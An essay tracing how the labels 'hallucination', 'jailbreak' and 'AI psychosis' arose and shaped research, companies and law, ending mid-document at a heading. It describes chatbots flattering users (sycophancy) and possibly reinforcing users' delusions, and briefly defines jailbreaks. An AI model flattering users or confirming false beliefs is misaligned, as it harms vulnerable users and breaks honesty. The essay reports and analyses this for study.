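# How new kinds of AI harm get their names, and what the names do to research, companies and law

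## What naming a harm does

Since late 2022, "hallucination", "jailbreak" and "AI psychosis" have entered everyday English as names for things that go wrong with AI chatbots. Each is a label, meaning a commonly used name for a kind of harm, whether or not anyone has defined it. Researchers have counted incidents under these labels, companies have changed their products, and courts and lawmakers have had to work out who is responsible for the damage. It is harder to tell how much of that happened because of the names, since people would presumably have complained about a chatbot's false answers whatever they were called.

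An AI hallucination is false or unsupported output that an AI system presents as fact, such as an invented court case with a believable name and citation. The word has been used in computing since at least 1982. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), which reviews the term's competing meanings, lists computer vision in 2000 among its early uses. Researchers in that field used it for something they wanted, such as filling in detail missing from a coarse or damaged image. Later work applied it to mistakes again, for example in automatic image captions.

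A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. iPhone owners had used the word since 2007 for removing Apple's restrictions from their phones. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within days users were applying the word to it. Jailbreaks are deliberate, unlike the false answers a chatbot can give to any user.

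"AI psychosis" is the popular label for cases in which psychotic symptoms appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility of such cases in a 2023 editorial, and journalists popularised the label in mid-2025. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI psychosis" only for the popular label and "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon, because the second term describes an association without implying a cause.

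### The machine and the clinical words

All three labels concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train such a model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. To answer a question, the model predicts a fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. A true sentence and a plausible false one can be about equally good continuations, and nothing in this basic procedure looks the answer up. (Many products now add a search step, which helps but does not close the gap.)

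In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust it towards the answers that raters liked. This kind of training also teaches models to refuse requests, and a jailbreak is a way around that training. Annotators prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not, according to research that Au Yeung and colleagues cite. As a side effect, a model adjusted to please them learns to agree with and flatter its users, which researchers call sycophancy.

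Measured rates of sycophancy depend on the test. SycEval, a test built on mathematics and medical questions, found that models dropped a correct answer to go along with a user's wrong one in 14.66% of cases. On EchoBench, which pairs medical images with biased prompts, the best proprietary model had a sycophancy rate of about 46%. The two tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so neither number is a general rate of sycophancy.

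Au Yeung and colleagues think sycophancy is central to AI-associated psychosis. They propose that the user's unusual idea shapes the AI's reply, the reply confirms the idea, and the two build on each other over many turns. They also say that nobody has established the causal link.

Psychosis is a loss of touch with shared reality, which clinicians see chiefly in delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. A hallucination, in the clinical sense, is a perception-like experience without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. But Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, usually leave "psychosis" itself undefined. They add that the standard definition of delusion does not clearly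 separate delusions from religious experience, superstition and conspiratorial thinking.

The borrowed words also fit their new uses loosely. A language model that "hallucinates" does not perceive anything. Reported cases of AI-associated psychosis mostly involve delusions and rarely clinical hallucinations, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

### Naming, blaming, claiming

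The most useful account of how a harm turns into a demand comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) examines what happens before a dispute reaches court. Most injuries never get that far, and most of these drop out early, when people do not notice they have been hurt or do not think anyone is at fault.

"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" divides the path from injury to dispute into steps. It starts with an injury that the injured person has not recognised as one, and "naming" is recognising it. "Blaming" is attributing the injury to the fault of another person or an organisation and believing that something might be done about it. A complaint against nobody in particular, such as one about the weather, is not blaming. "Claiming" is asking the party held responsible for a remedy. There is a dispute if that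 party refuses all or part of the claim, and delay can count as refusal.

Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when workers came to see their breathing as a problem. A worker who then held the employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible had moved on to blaming.

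Felstiner and colleagues define naming as "saying to oneself that a particular experience has been injurious", which a person can do without coining or knowing a special word. A public label may help many people recognize an injury at the same time, but it is easy to credit the label with effects that came from the recognition itself. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or refer to this framework, criticizes it as too linear and puts more weight on the surrounding institutions and on the audiences with whom injured people discuss their problem.

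The coining of "sexual harassment" in 1975 shows both the power and the limits of a label. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) traces the history. In the autumn of 1974, Lin Farley, a journalist and activist, was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell University. When the women in the class compared experiences, they found that every one of them had quit or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved towards her. Then Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old administrative assistant, came for help. She had resigned after the stress of fending off a professor's advances made her ill, and had failed to get unemployment compensation.

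Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, were planning a public meeting and needed a word for the publicity. According to *Until 1975, 'Sexual Harassment' Was the Menace With No Name* (Blakemore, 2018), they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before choosing "sexual harassment". Farley explained, "We all needed to be talking about the same thing." On 4 May 1975, about 275 women came to the meeting in Ithaca, New York, and about 20 testified. The *New York Times* ran a story that August. Meyer and Sauvigné also commissioned a survey, in which more than 75 percent of respondents had experienced harassment. That figure covers only the women who answered, not working women in general.

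People in a classroom recognized the harm before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Deciding who was to blame took longer and was disputed. Employers described the advances as personal matters or "bad manners". Women who sued argued that an employer who tolerated such conduct was discriminating by sex, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids. Five of six federal district courts that issued opinions between 1974 and 1976 rejected the argument. The first win came in April 1976, in *Williams v. Saxbe*. A federal appeals court accepted the principle in July 1977, and the Supreme Court did so in 1986.

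The name did not cause the first lawsuits. The earliest of the six rulings dates from August 1974, months before anyone in Ithaca had chosen a term. Three of the six plaintiffs were African American women, and Baker argues that familiarity with race discrimination law gave them the idea of using Title VII. The statute and the model of racial harassment already existed. The label plausibly let a typist, a student and a coal miner describe their separate troubles as the same problem, which reporters could then cover and officials could survey. Baker says the activists' publicity contributed to the reversals on appeal, which seems about right, but the publicity, the organisations and the word arrived together, so we cannot separate their effects.

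People who agreed on the term "sexual harassment" still disagreed about what it covered. Wisconsin's 1978 statute covered only employers who made job benefits depend on sexual contact or intercourse. Michigan passed a much broader prohibition in 1980. Women in construction and mining, who faced hostility from co-workers more than propositions from a boss, pressed for rules that also covered a hostile working environment, and federal guidelines eventually did. By the time of the #MeToo movement, the phrase had become a standard part of corporate orientation sessions, and Farley wrote that it had been "co-opted, sanitized".

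### Labels, case definitions and diagnoses

Wisconsin and Michigan used the same label but disagreed about the rule for applying it. When researchers use such a rule to decide which events count as instances of a harm, they call it a case definition. A diagnosis, by contrast, is a category that a clinician applies to a patient, normally one from an official manual.

Researchers use "AI psychosis" to mean different things. In a 2025 paper, Au Yeung and co-authors defined it as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Nielsen and Osler object that this definition would include an anxious patient whose worry and insomnia got worse, though such a patient has not lost touch with reality. The 2026 paper by Au Yeung and a different group of co-authors refers only to psychotic symptoms, so using its definition could give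 a much smaller number of cases on the same hospital ward. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the phrase only as a description and state that they are not proposing a diagnosis.

Felstiner and colleagues saw that researchers who impose a definition when counting injuries may miss harms that fall outside it, but that if they let people define the harm for themselves, different people will count different things.

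If psychiatrists did settle on criteria, a further question would be whether those criteria described a real condition. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, split that question into validity and utility. They call a diagnosis valid if it marks off something distinct. For a condition known only by its symptoms, this means there is a "zone of rarity" around it, with few patients whose symptoms fall between it and neighbouring conditions, or between it and normality. Conditions defined at a deeper level qualify if the defining feature is clearly different, as the extra chromosome is in Down's syndrome. Utility is a lower bar, which a diagnosis meets if it provides non-trivial information about how a patient will fare or respond to treatment, or yields testable propositions about biological and social correlates.

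By this standard most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, have not been shown to be valid, though many are invaluable. Validity is all or nothing, while usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the user. Kendell and Jablensky remark that schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. The evidence on AI-associated psychosis is mostly press stories, single case reports and early observational data, which is too thin to show whether a zone of rarity separates it from other conditions. Its usefulness could be shown sooner, for instance if the category prompted doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and the answers changed the treatment.

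Naming a harm can lead people to treat a provisional label as if it named something already shown to exist, a mistake called reification. Kendell and Jablensky observe that once a diagnostic concept comes into general use, people start to treat it as an entity that explains the symptoms. This reasoning is circular, because the symptoms were the only grounds for applying the label. The term "AI psychosis" adds another risk because it includes the supposed cause. Someone who says that a man believes his chatbot is a god "because he has AI psychosis" has assumed both that he has a disorder and that AI caused it.

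### When the people and the words change

People, unlike rocks, can change because they have been classified, and that change then alters the class. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006). His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began diagnosing around 1970. Patients at first showed two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and clinicians came to expect the larger number. Therapists, talk shows and conferences all contributed to the change.

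Hacking claims that multiple personality was not a way to be a person, to experience oneself and deal with others, in 1955, but that it was by 1985. He thinks it is pointless to argue about whether there "really were" multiple personalities in 1955. He also claims that high-functioning autism became a new way to be a person, though he thinks it absurd to say that no such people existed earlier. So a looping effect does not show that a condition is fake. Hacking also lists counting among the activities that can help create a kind of person, so a survey of a new disorder can help create the kind of person it counts.

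Of the three AI labels, "AI psychosis" is the obvious candidate for looping, since the other two classify outputs and attacks rather than people. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that people may come to interpret their experiences through a label they met online, or through a conversation with a chatbot. This is plausible, but the researchers have no measurements of it.

A word's meaning can also widen without the people it describes causing the change. In *Concept Creep* (2016), Haslam argued that psychology's terms for harm had been expanding outward to new kinds of thing and downward to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The term later spread outward to offices and the internet, and downward to acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal power.

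There is better evidence that psychological terms have broadened than that diagnoses have. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 in which terms such as "trauma", "addiction" and "bullying" became more frequent, and some became broader. But a meta-analysis of studies in which the same people were diagnosed under successive editions of the DSM found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, including autism, did expand. The use of a term can therefore broaden without a change in its official definition. Haslam and colleagues note that broader concepts draw attention to neglected suffering but risk trivialising the most severe cases.

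The term "AI psychosis" may already be spreading to both different problems and milder ones. Au Yeung and colleagues worry that people are using it for mania without psychosis and for intense emotional dependence, and that it could become slang for ordinary heavy use. Their concern is partly practical, because nobody can track a condition whose name means something different in each report.

These ideas suggest three questions to ask about each label: what people start to count once they have it, whom they hold responsible, and which institution takes up the problem. Depending on the label, people might count false statements, broken refusals or patients. "Jailbreak" draws attention to the user who got past the restrictions, though one can equally blame the developer whose restrictions failed, while "AI psychosis" implies that the AI is to blame. The label is a poor guide to which institution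 will respond. "Psychosis" suggests a problem for psychiatrists, but in December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General wrote to the leading AI companies, warning of "sycophantic and delusional" AI. The letter treated the problem as a danger to the public from a product, and applied the clinical term "delusional" to the software.

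## "Hallucination" before ChatGPT, 1982 to 2022

"Hallucination" has been used in computing for longer than the other two labels. For about forty years nearly everyone who used it was a researcher, and they disagreed about whether a hallucination was a bad thing.

"Hallucinate" meant to be mistaken before it was used for a medical symptom. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* traces the earlier sense to a satirical poem of 1540, about a century before the physician Thomas Browne used "hallucination" for faulty vision. Computer scientists were using the word by the early 1970s. Grant Barrett, head of lexicography at Dictionary.com, says in the Sun Journal that scientists trying to make computers read handwriting used it for the machine's misreadings, and CBS News dates one such paper to 1971.

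### A program that read what it expected

The best-documented early complaint concerns FRUMP, the Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program, which Gerald DeJong built at Yale in the late 1970s to summarise stories from a news wire. FRUMP had a "sketchy script" for each kind of event it could handle. It picked a script for each incoming story, used it to predict the story's contents, and then looked for a reading of the text that satisfied the predictions. This saved a lot of work, because checking for expected items is easier than working out what an arbitrary sentence means. In an abstract in The Finite String Newsletter's *Abstracts of Current Literature* (1980), DeJong wrote that FRUMP "continually jumps to conclusions". DeJong was describing the method rather than apologising for it, and credited the predictions with making the program robust.

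The program makes mistakes when it picks the wrong script. Suppose a story begins by reporting that a minister's resignation has shaken the capital. A program that takes "shaken" as a sign of an earthquake will look for a place and a death toll. If the story happens to contain a city and a number, the summary will describe an earthquake.

John Tait called this problem "the hallucination of matches" in a Cambridge doctoral dissertation of December 1982. Pearson (2024) revisits the passage in *Why “Hallucination”?*. Tait argued that FRUMP had in effect seen a text that fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says". The word suits that failure well, since the program reported something that was not on the page. But Tait objected even more to the lack of any warning, a complaint much like one people now make about chatbots. DeJong had called FRUMP robust, and Tait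 could not see how that word applied to a system that got a text completely wrong and gave no sign of difficulty. Tait thought it would probably be better for the program to report that it could not process the text.

Tait had a competing summariser, Scrabble, which *Automatic summarising of English texts* presents as much less likely to mislead than some earlier systems. It differed partly in how it chose a topic. *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers* gives the example of Jack, who takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in a basket, pays and goes home. Tuna is food, so Scrabble starts with three candidate topics: eating in a restaurant, shopping at a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. It drops a topic once the parts of the text that the topic failed to predict outnumber the parts it predicted. Scrabble drops the restaurant after the first sentence.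 The kitchen has one success and one failure after Jack uses the basket, so Scrabble keeps it until he pays. The analysis took almost nine seconds on an IBM mainframe.

### Fingerprints and faces

Eric Mjolsness used "hallucination" for an intended result in the thesis *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986). Mjolsness submitted it to the California Institute of Technology on 2 September 1985, but the title page gives 1986 as the year of the degree, so both dates circulate. Mjolsness wanted a network that would clean up fingerprint images. Examiners match prints by the points where ridges end or branch. A complete print has 50 to 150 of these points, and about twelve are enough for a match. But a sweat pore can leave a hole in a ridge, and a smudge can bridge two ridges, and either one looks like a real ending or branch.

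The network consisted of simple units that stood for black or white points. In the basic design Mjolsness started from, each unit is either +1 or −1 and repeatedly takes a new value that depends on the others:

$$s_i' = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_j T_{ij}\,s_j - h_i\Big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the current value of unit $j$, $T_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$, $h_i$ is a threshold, and sgn keeps only the sign of the result. With suitable connections, the units stop changing once they reach one of a set of stable patterns. Mjolsness tried to choose the connections so that the stable patterns would be clean, fingerprint-like stripes. The first stage, which Mjolsness called "hallucination", was to turn random input into plausible ridges. The second was to make the output depend on the input, so that a noisy print would lead to a similar clean one. This worked on one-dimensional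 slices of a print, but Mjolsness did not achieve a satisfactory two-dimensional version.

Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, took on a similar problem at Carnegie Mellon University. Faces in surveillance footage are often tiny, and ordinary enlargement only blurs them. Baker and Kanade collected 596 frontal photographs of 278 people and lined up the eyes and noses. For each point in the enlarged picture, their program found the photograph that looked most like the blurry input at that spot. It copied how sharply brightness changed there, then solved for the picture that best fitted this copied detail while still matching the original when shrunk. A few images of 12 by 16 pixels could yield one of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels as each small image. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

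The program beat a standard enlargement method by a wide margin on faces. It did worse than the standard method on other images, mostly outdoor scenes, as expected when all the detail comes from faces. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that "no new information has been added". They also counted it as an advantage that someone viewing an enlarged face would be much more confident about whether they had seen the person before. This is slightly alarming now, because the added confidence comes from detail that the program took from other people's faces.

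Baker and Kanade offered a second name for this kind of method, "recogstruction", in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), but "hallucination" caught on instead.

### How the word became a complaint

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) credits Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term in computer vision, but Mjolsness had used it about fifteen years earlier. The survey correctly notes that vision researchers made use of hallucination before anyone in their field treated it as an error.

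Andrej Karpathy's use of the word falls somewhere between the two. His *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) described small networks that generate text one character at a time. One, trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, produced an imitation article with a link to a plausible Yahoo address that did not exist. "The model just hallucinated it," Karpathy wrote. A later caption calls a page of fake mathematics "more hallucinated algebraic geometry". Karpathy plainly enjoyed both, although the made-up link is arguably a mistake and the fake mathematics was the point of the exercise.

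Hallucination was unwelcome in machine translation. The older statistical systems often produced clumsy sentences, which gave readers some warning that a translation might be wrong. The neural systems that replaced them usually produced smooth ones. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) concluded that neural systems were not robust when conditions differed much from those in training, for instance when the text came from an unfamiliar subject area. Ji and colleagues note that early work comparing the two technologies had already described neural systems giving up accuracy for fluency, without calling it hallucination.

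Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues then supplied the word in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), published through Google. They described translations "completely untethered from the source material, which we term *hallucinations*". The phrase "which we term" suggests that they saw the word as their own choice. They also found such translations easy to produce, and worried about the effect on users' trust.

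*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adopted the 2018 definition of hallucination, fluent output unrelated to the source, and proposed that it is more common on unfamiliar kinds of text. Annotators judged separately whether each translation was fluent and whether it was adequate, meaning that it conveyed the content of the original. On unfamiliar text, 35% of the neural translations were fluent but inadequate, compared with 4% of the statistical ones. In total, 57% of the statistical translations were inadequate, but their failures were much easier to notice. The new word seems to have helped prompt the question, but the judgements of fluency and adequacy used to answer it did not depend on the word.

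Researchers also divided hallucinations into types. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished "detached" translations, which have nothing to do with the source, from "oscillatory" ones, which repeat words or phrases. They showed that specific patterns of noise in the training data could produce both. In image captioning, "object hallucination" came to mean mentioning an object that is not in the picture. Researchers working on automatic summaries separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The table gives an invented example of each type.

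| Type | What the system received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Detached translation | "Le train part à midi" (the train leaves at noon) | "The committee approved the fishing quota" |
| Oscillatory translation | "Le train part à midi" | "The train leaves the train leaves the train leaves" |
| Object hallucination | A photograph of an empty kitchen | "A woman washes dishes at the sink" |
| Intrinsic hallucination | "The council voted on Tuesday to close the pool" | "The council voted to keep the pool open" |
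| Extrinsic hallucination | "The council voted on Tuesday to close the pool" | "The council voted to close the pool, which lost money last year" |

The extrinsic example might be true, since the pool may have lost money and the system may have picked that up from its training data. It still counts as a hallucination, because the test is whether the summary is faithful to the document, not whether it is accurate about the world. A researcher who counted only false statements would leave it out and report a lower rate for the same summaries. Checking against a document is also manageable, because the judge needs only the source and the output. When a chatbot answers a question from its training alone, the judge has no such document to check against.

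By 2022 the category had become rather loose. Ji and colleagues also list, as hallucinatory content, translations that jump abruptly to the end of the sentence or stay mostly in the original language. A French sentence left in French is a useless translation, but "hallucination" is an odd name for it because the system has not made anything up. Engineers seem to have extended the term outward to new kinds of error, much as Haslam described for terms in psychology.

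### Did the industry choose the word to flatter its machines?

The writer Naomi Klein has argued that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI settled on "hallucinate" as the term for their machines' errors, and that it feeds "the sector's most cherished mythology". The word suggests perception and consciousness, so even admitting a failure makes the machine sound as if it has a mind. Pearson, who teaches science fiction and media studies, found this argument satisfying enough to suspect confirmation bias, and so looked at the early papers.

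There was reason to suspect that the term came from AI companies. Ben Zimmer, a linguist who writes for the *Wall Street Journal*, had traced its AI use to Karpathy's post and the 2018 translation paper, which point to OpenAI and Google. Pearson replies that researchers had coined the term more than once decades earlier. Tait and Mjolsness were working in the 1980s and were not selling chatbots. People may well have thought of the word independently, since it is a fairly obvious metaphor for a program that finds what is not there, and Pearson could not find a direct citation of Mjolsness in the 1999 version of the faces paper.

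The details of the early uses make it look even less likely that the word was chosen to flatter the technology. Tait was criticising someone else's program and had a rival one to promote. Karpathy helped found OpenAI, but he wrote his post in May 2015, seven months before the company was founded. A commercial motive is most plausible for the 2018 paper, and Pearson points out that it mentions the loss of users' trust before the danger of misleading them. But it does mention both, and its abstract calls the translations "highly pathological", an unflattering description of a product.

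Klein's charge is wrong as an account of why researchers coined the word, but Klein may not have been making that claim. Saying that an industry "settled on" a term is a claim about why it kept the term, which we cannot learn from papers written in the 1980s. Pearson agrees that the word has been "a boon for hucksters" since AI became fashionable.

Inertia probably explains much of why companies used the word "hallucination". Ji and colleagues' survey appeared in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, so the companies' own researchers already had a familiar technical term when the public started asking about false answers. The word was also convenient. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems", which makes the fault sound common to every company's models, though "error" would have spread the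 responsibility just as widely. Showing that the word's flattering tone mattered would require something like a record of a company weighing "hallucination" against a blunter word.

Pearson's history does give Klein's suspicion some support in another way, because the public adopted only one of the word's two meanings. For Baker and Kanade, every added pixel was a hallucination, including the ones that turned out right. Pearson thinks this meaning suits chatbots better, because they produce true and false sentences by the same procedure. Critics who prefer the word "bullshit" hold a similar view. In the sense the public adopted, only the errors are hallucinations, so they look like lapses in a system that otherwise reports the facts. This makes the product look better, though the sense goes back to Tait, who used the word to argue that such a system should not be called robust.

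## What "hallucination" did after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

The Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com both picked "hallucinate" as their word of the year for 2023. Cambridge had added a new sense, in which an AI that hallucinates "produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023). Searches for the word on Dictionary.com rose 46% from a year earlier.

Cambridge's definition is simpler than the ones engineers had been using. It covers any false statement from an AI, but excludes true additions that the source text doesn't support, which summarisation researchers had counted as hallucinations.

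### Hundreds of definitions

*AI Hallucinations* searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 3,753 records. Of these, 333 defined AI hallucination in language models, either directly or by relying on another work's definition. The databases overlap, so the number of distinct papers may be lower. The review concluded that no consistent definition existed. Even within machine translation, one paper called hallucinations "fluent but inadequate" and another called them abnormal and unrelated to the source, so a garbled translation could fit the second description but not the first.

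The reviewers found hardly any definitions of "hallucination" from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT. After its release, doctors, lawyers and teachers wrote their own, with meanings that ranged from a departure from established knowledge to talking nonsense. The reviewers used ChatGPT to extract the key points of the definitions. ChatGPT can itself hallucinate, but they printed all 333 definitions in an appendix, so readers can check the results.

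Specialists were not much more careful with the term. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It began with 164 papers, mainly from the field's main archive, and kept the 103 that were substantially about hallucination. Only 44 of these defined the term, and the audit found 31 different frameworks for it. Yet 87 of the papers measured hallucination, so at least 43 did so without defining it.

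The measurements varied too. About 35% of the papers that measured hallucination used statistical scores alone, 25 different ones in all, and only about 10% relied on human judges alone. Some of the scores, such as ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so a correct paraphrase can score low and a sentence that copies the reference but drops a crucial "not" can score high.

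Translators and doctors have reason to worry about different errors, so different definitions of "hallucination" would matter less if every paper stated its own. But not every paper does, and readers may compare two rates without knowing that they measure different things.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed researchers, mostly academics, and got 171 usable responses. More than 92% considered hallucination a weakness of language models, though about 12% connected it with creativity. When asked about other names, 54% either preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative, so the figure doesn't show that most respondents endorsed the term. About 40% of the rest suggested "fabrication". The team recruited partly through social media and direct messages, so the percentages may not represent the field.

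*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, a 2026 report, still finds definitions of hallucination inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. A November 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, counts unsupported treatment advice, answers that do not fit the patient, and invented citations as hallucinations. It also cites a study that attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations it found to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, although the same kind of error would be called a mistake if a doctor made it.

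### "Confabulation" and "bullshit"

In May 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and the humanities computing researcher Kristoffer Nielbo objected to the word "hallucination" in an editorial. They argued that a language model has no senses, and that its errors come from its data and prompts. They also argued that the metaphor stigmatises people with mental illness, especially schizophrenia, by linking their symptoms to a machine's faults. Later that year, Østergaard raised the possibility that chatbots could feed delusions.

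The first objection is right about the literal meaning, although computing has many metaphors that are literally false, such as "virus". The second depends on how people react to the word, not on its definition. Østergaard and Nielbo proposed more specific labels, including "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. These fit errors of inference fairly well, but they fit an invented book title less well, since the model has not generalised from anything in particular.

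"Confabulation" has had more support. In medicine it means filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive, as some people with dementia do. Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that this is closer to what a language model does, because the model makes things up rather than seeing things that are not there. They concede the word is less familiar and less evocative.

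But confabulation, like hallucination, is something a mind does. In August 2023 a psychiatrist recommended the term in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, partly to avoid stigma. The doctor whose article had prompted the letter agreed that "hallucination" should go, but replied that the phrase "without the intention of deceit" implies something capable of having intentions. It is also unclear why a term for a symptom of dementia would stigmatize patients less than a term for a symptom of schizophrenia.

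The best argument for "confabulation" may be that researchers can define it more narrowly than "hallucination". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, that is, answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes common misconceptions that a model repeats every time and systematic failures of reasoning.

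The narrower definition also suggests a way to test for confabulation. A program can send a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they vary, without needing the correct answer. Wide variation is a warning sign of confabulation. The test will miss falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, but those have a different cause and probably need a different remedy.

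de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, divide the territory differently. They reserve "confabulation" for chatbots and think "hallucination" suits speech-recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words nobody said, especially during silence or background noise. Here there is at least a signal to misread. They too exclude a chatbot that repeats an error from its training data, which they call misinformed.

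Other critics prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) applied the idea to chatbots, and three philosophers at the University of Glasgow developed it in a 2024 paper.

The Glasgow philosophers argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have must come from its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text. The philosophers acknowledge that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. They call sentences produced with this indifference "soft" bullshit, which requires no attempt to mislead, but are less sure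 that ChatGPT produces "hard" bullshit, which requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims.

On this view a chatbot's true answers are bullshit too, so the philosophers also reject "confabulation", which suggests that something unusual happens only when the answer is wrong.

But their description of ChatGPT's design fits the chatbots of 2023 better than current ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate, and that later training reduces false answers. Some models now decline a large share of the questions they cannot answer. "Indifferent to truth" is an odd description of a system whose developers have trained it not to answer when it is likely to be wrong, even if one holds that a program does not care about anything.

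"Bullshit" is also useless for counting. If everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, every model scores 100% and no improvement can lower the score.

### The same answers, two rates

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer the other 10. Dividing the wrong answers by all 100 questions gives a hallucination rate of 30%, which is how often a user can expect a false answer. Dividing them by the 40 questions the model did not get right gives a rate of 75%, which is how often the model gives a false answer when it does not have the right one.

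This choice can reverse the ranking of two models. A second model that gets 20 right and 35 wrong, and declines 45, looks worse than the first by the first measure, at 35%, but much better by the second, at 44%.

Both measures are in use. OpenAI's SimpleQA sorts answers to short factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI wants a model to answer as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, treats the share of all questions answered wrongly as the hallucination rate. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the second measure in AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge in several professional fields.

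Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic, answered 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis also calculates an overall index for the test, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, which implies that it got roughly 22% of the questions wrong and left about 10% unanswered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 22% by OpenAI's measure and about 69% by Artificial Analysis's.

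| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 22% | about 69% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 33% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 99% |

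The two tests use different questions, so readers cannot use the table to rank Claude Fable 5.1 against the OpenAI models. The table does show that the same answers give Claude Fable 5.1 a rate of 22% or 69%, depending on the denominator, and a headline could accurately report either figure.

A model can also do well on the second measure while answering few questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. Avoiding wrong answers is useful, but it isn't enough to make a model a good source of facts. Both measures also leave out the older question of whether a summary or translation is faithful to its source.

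### Why a model guesses

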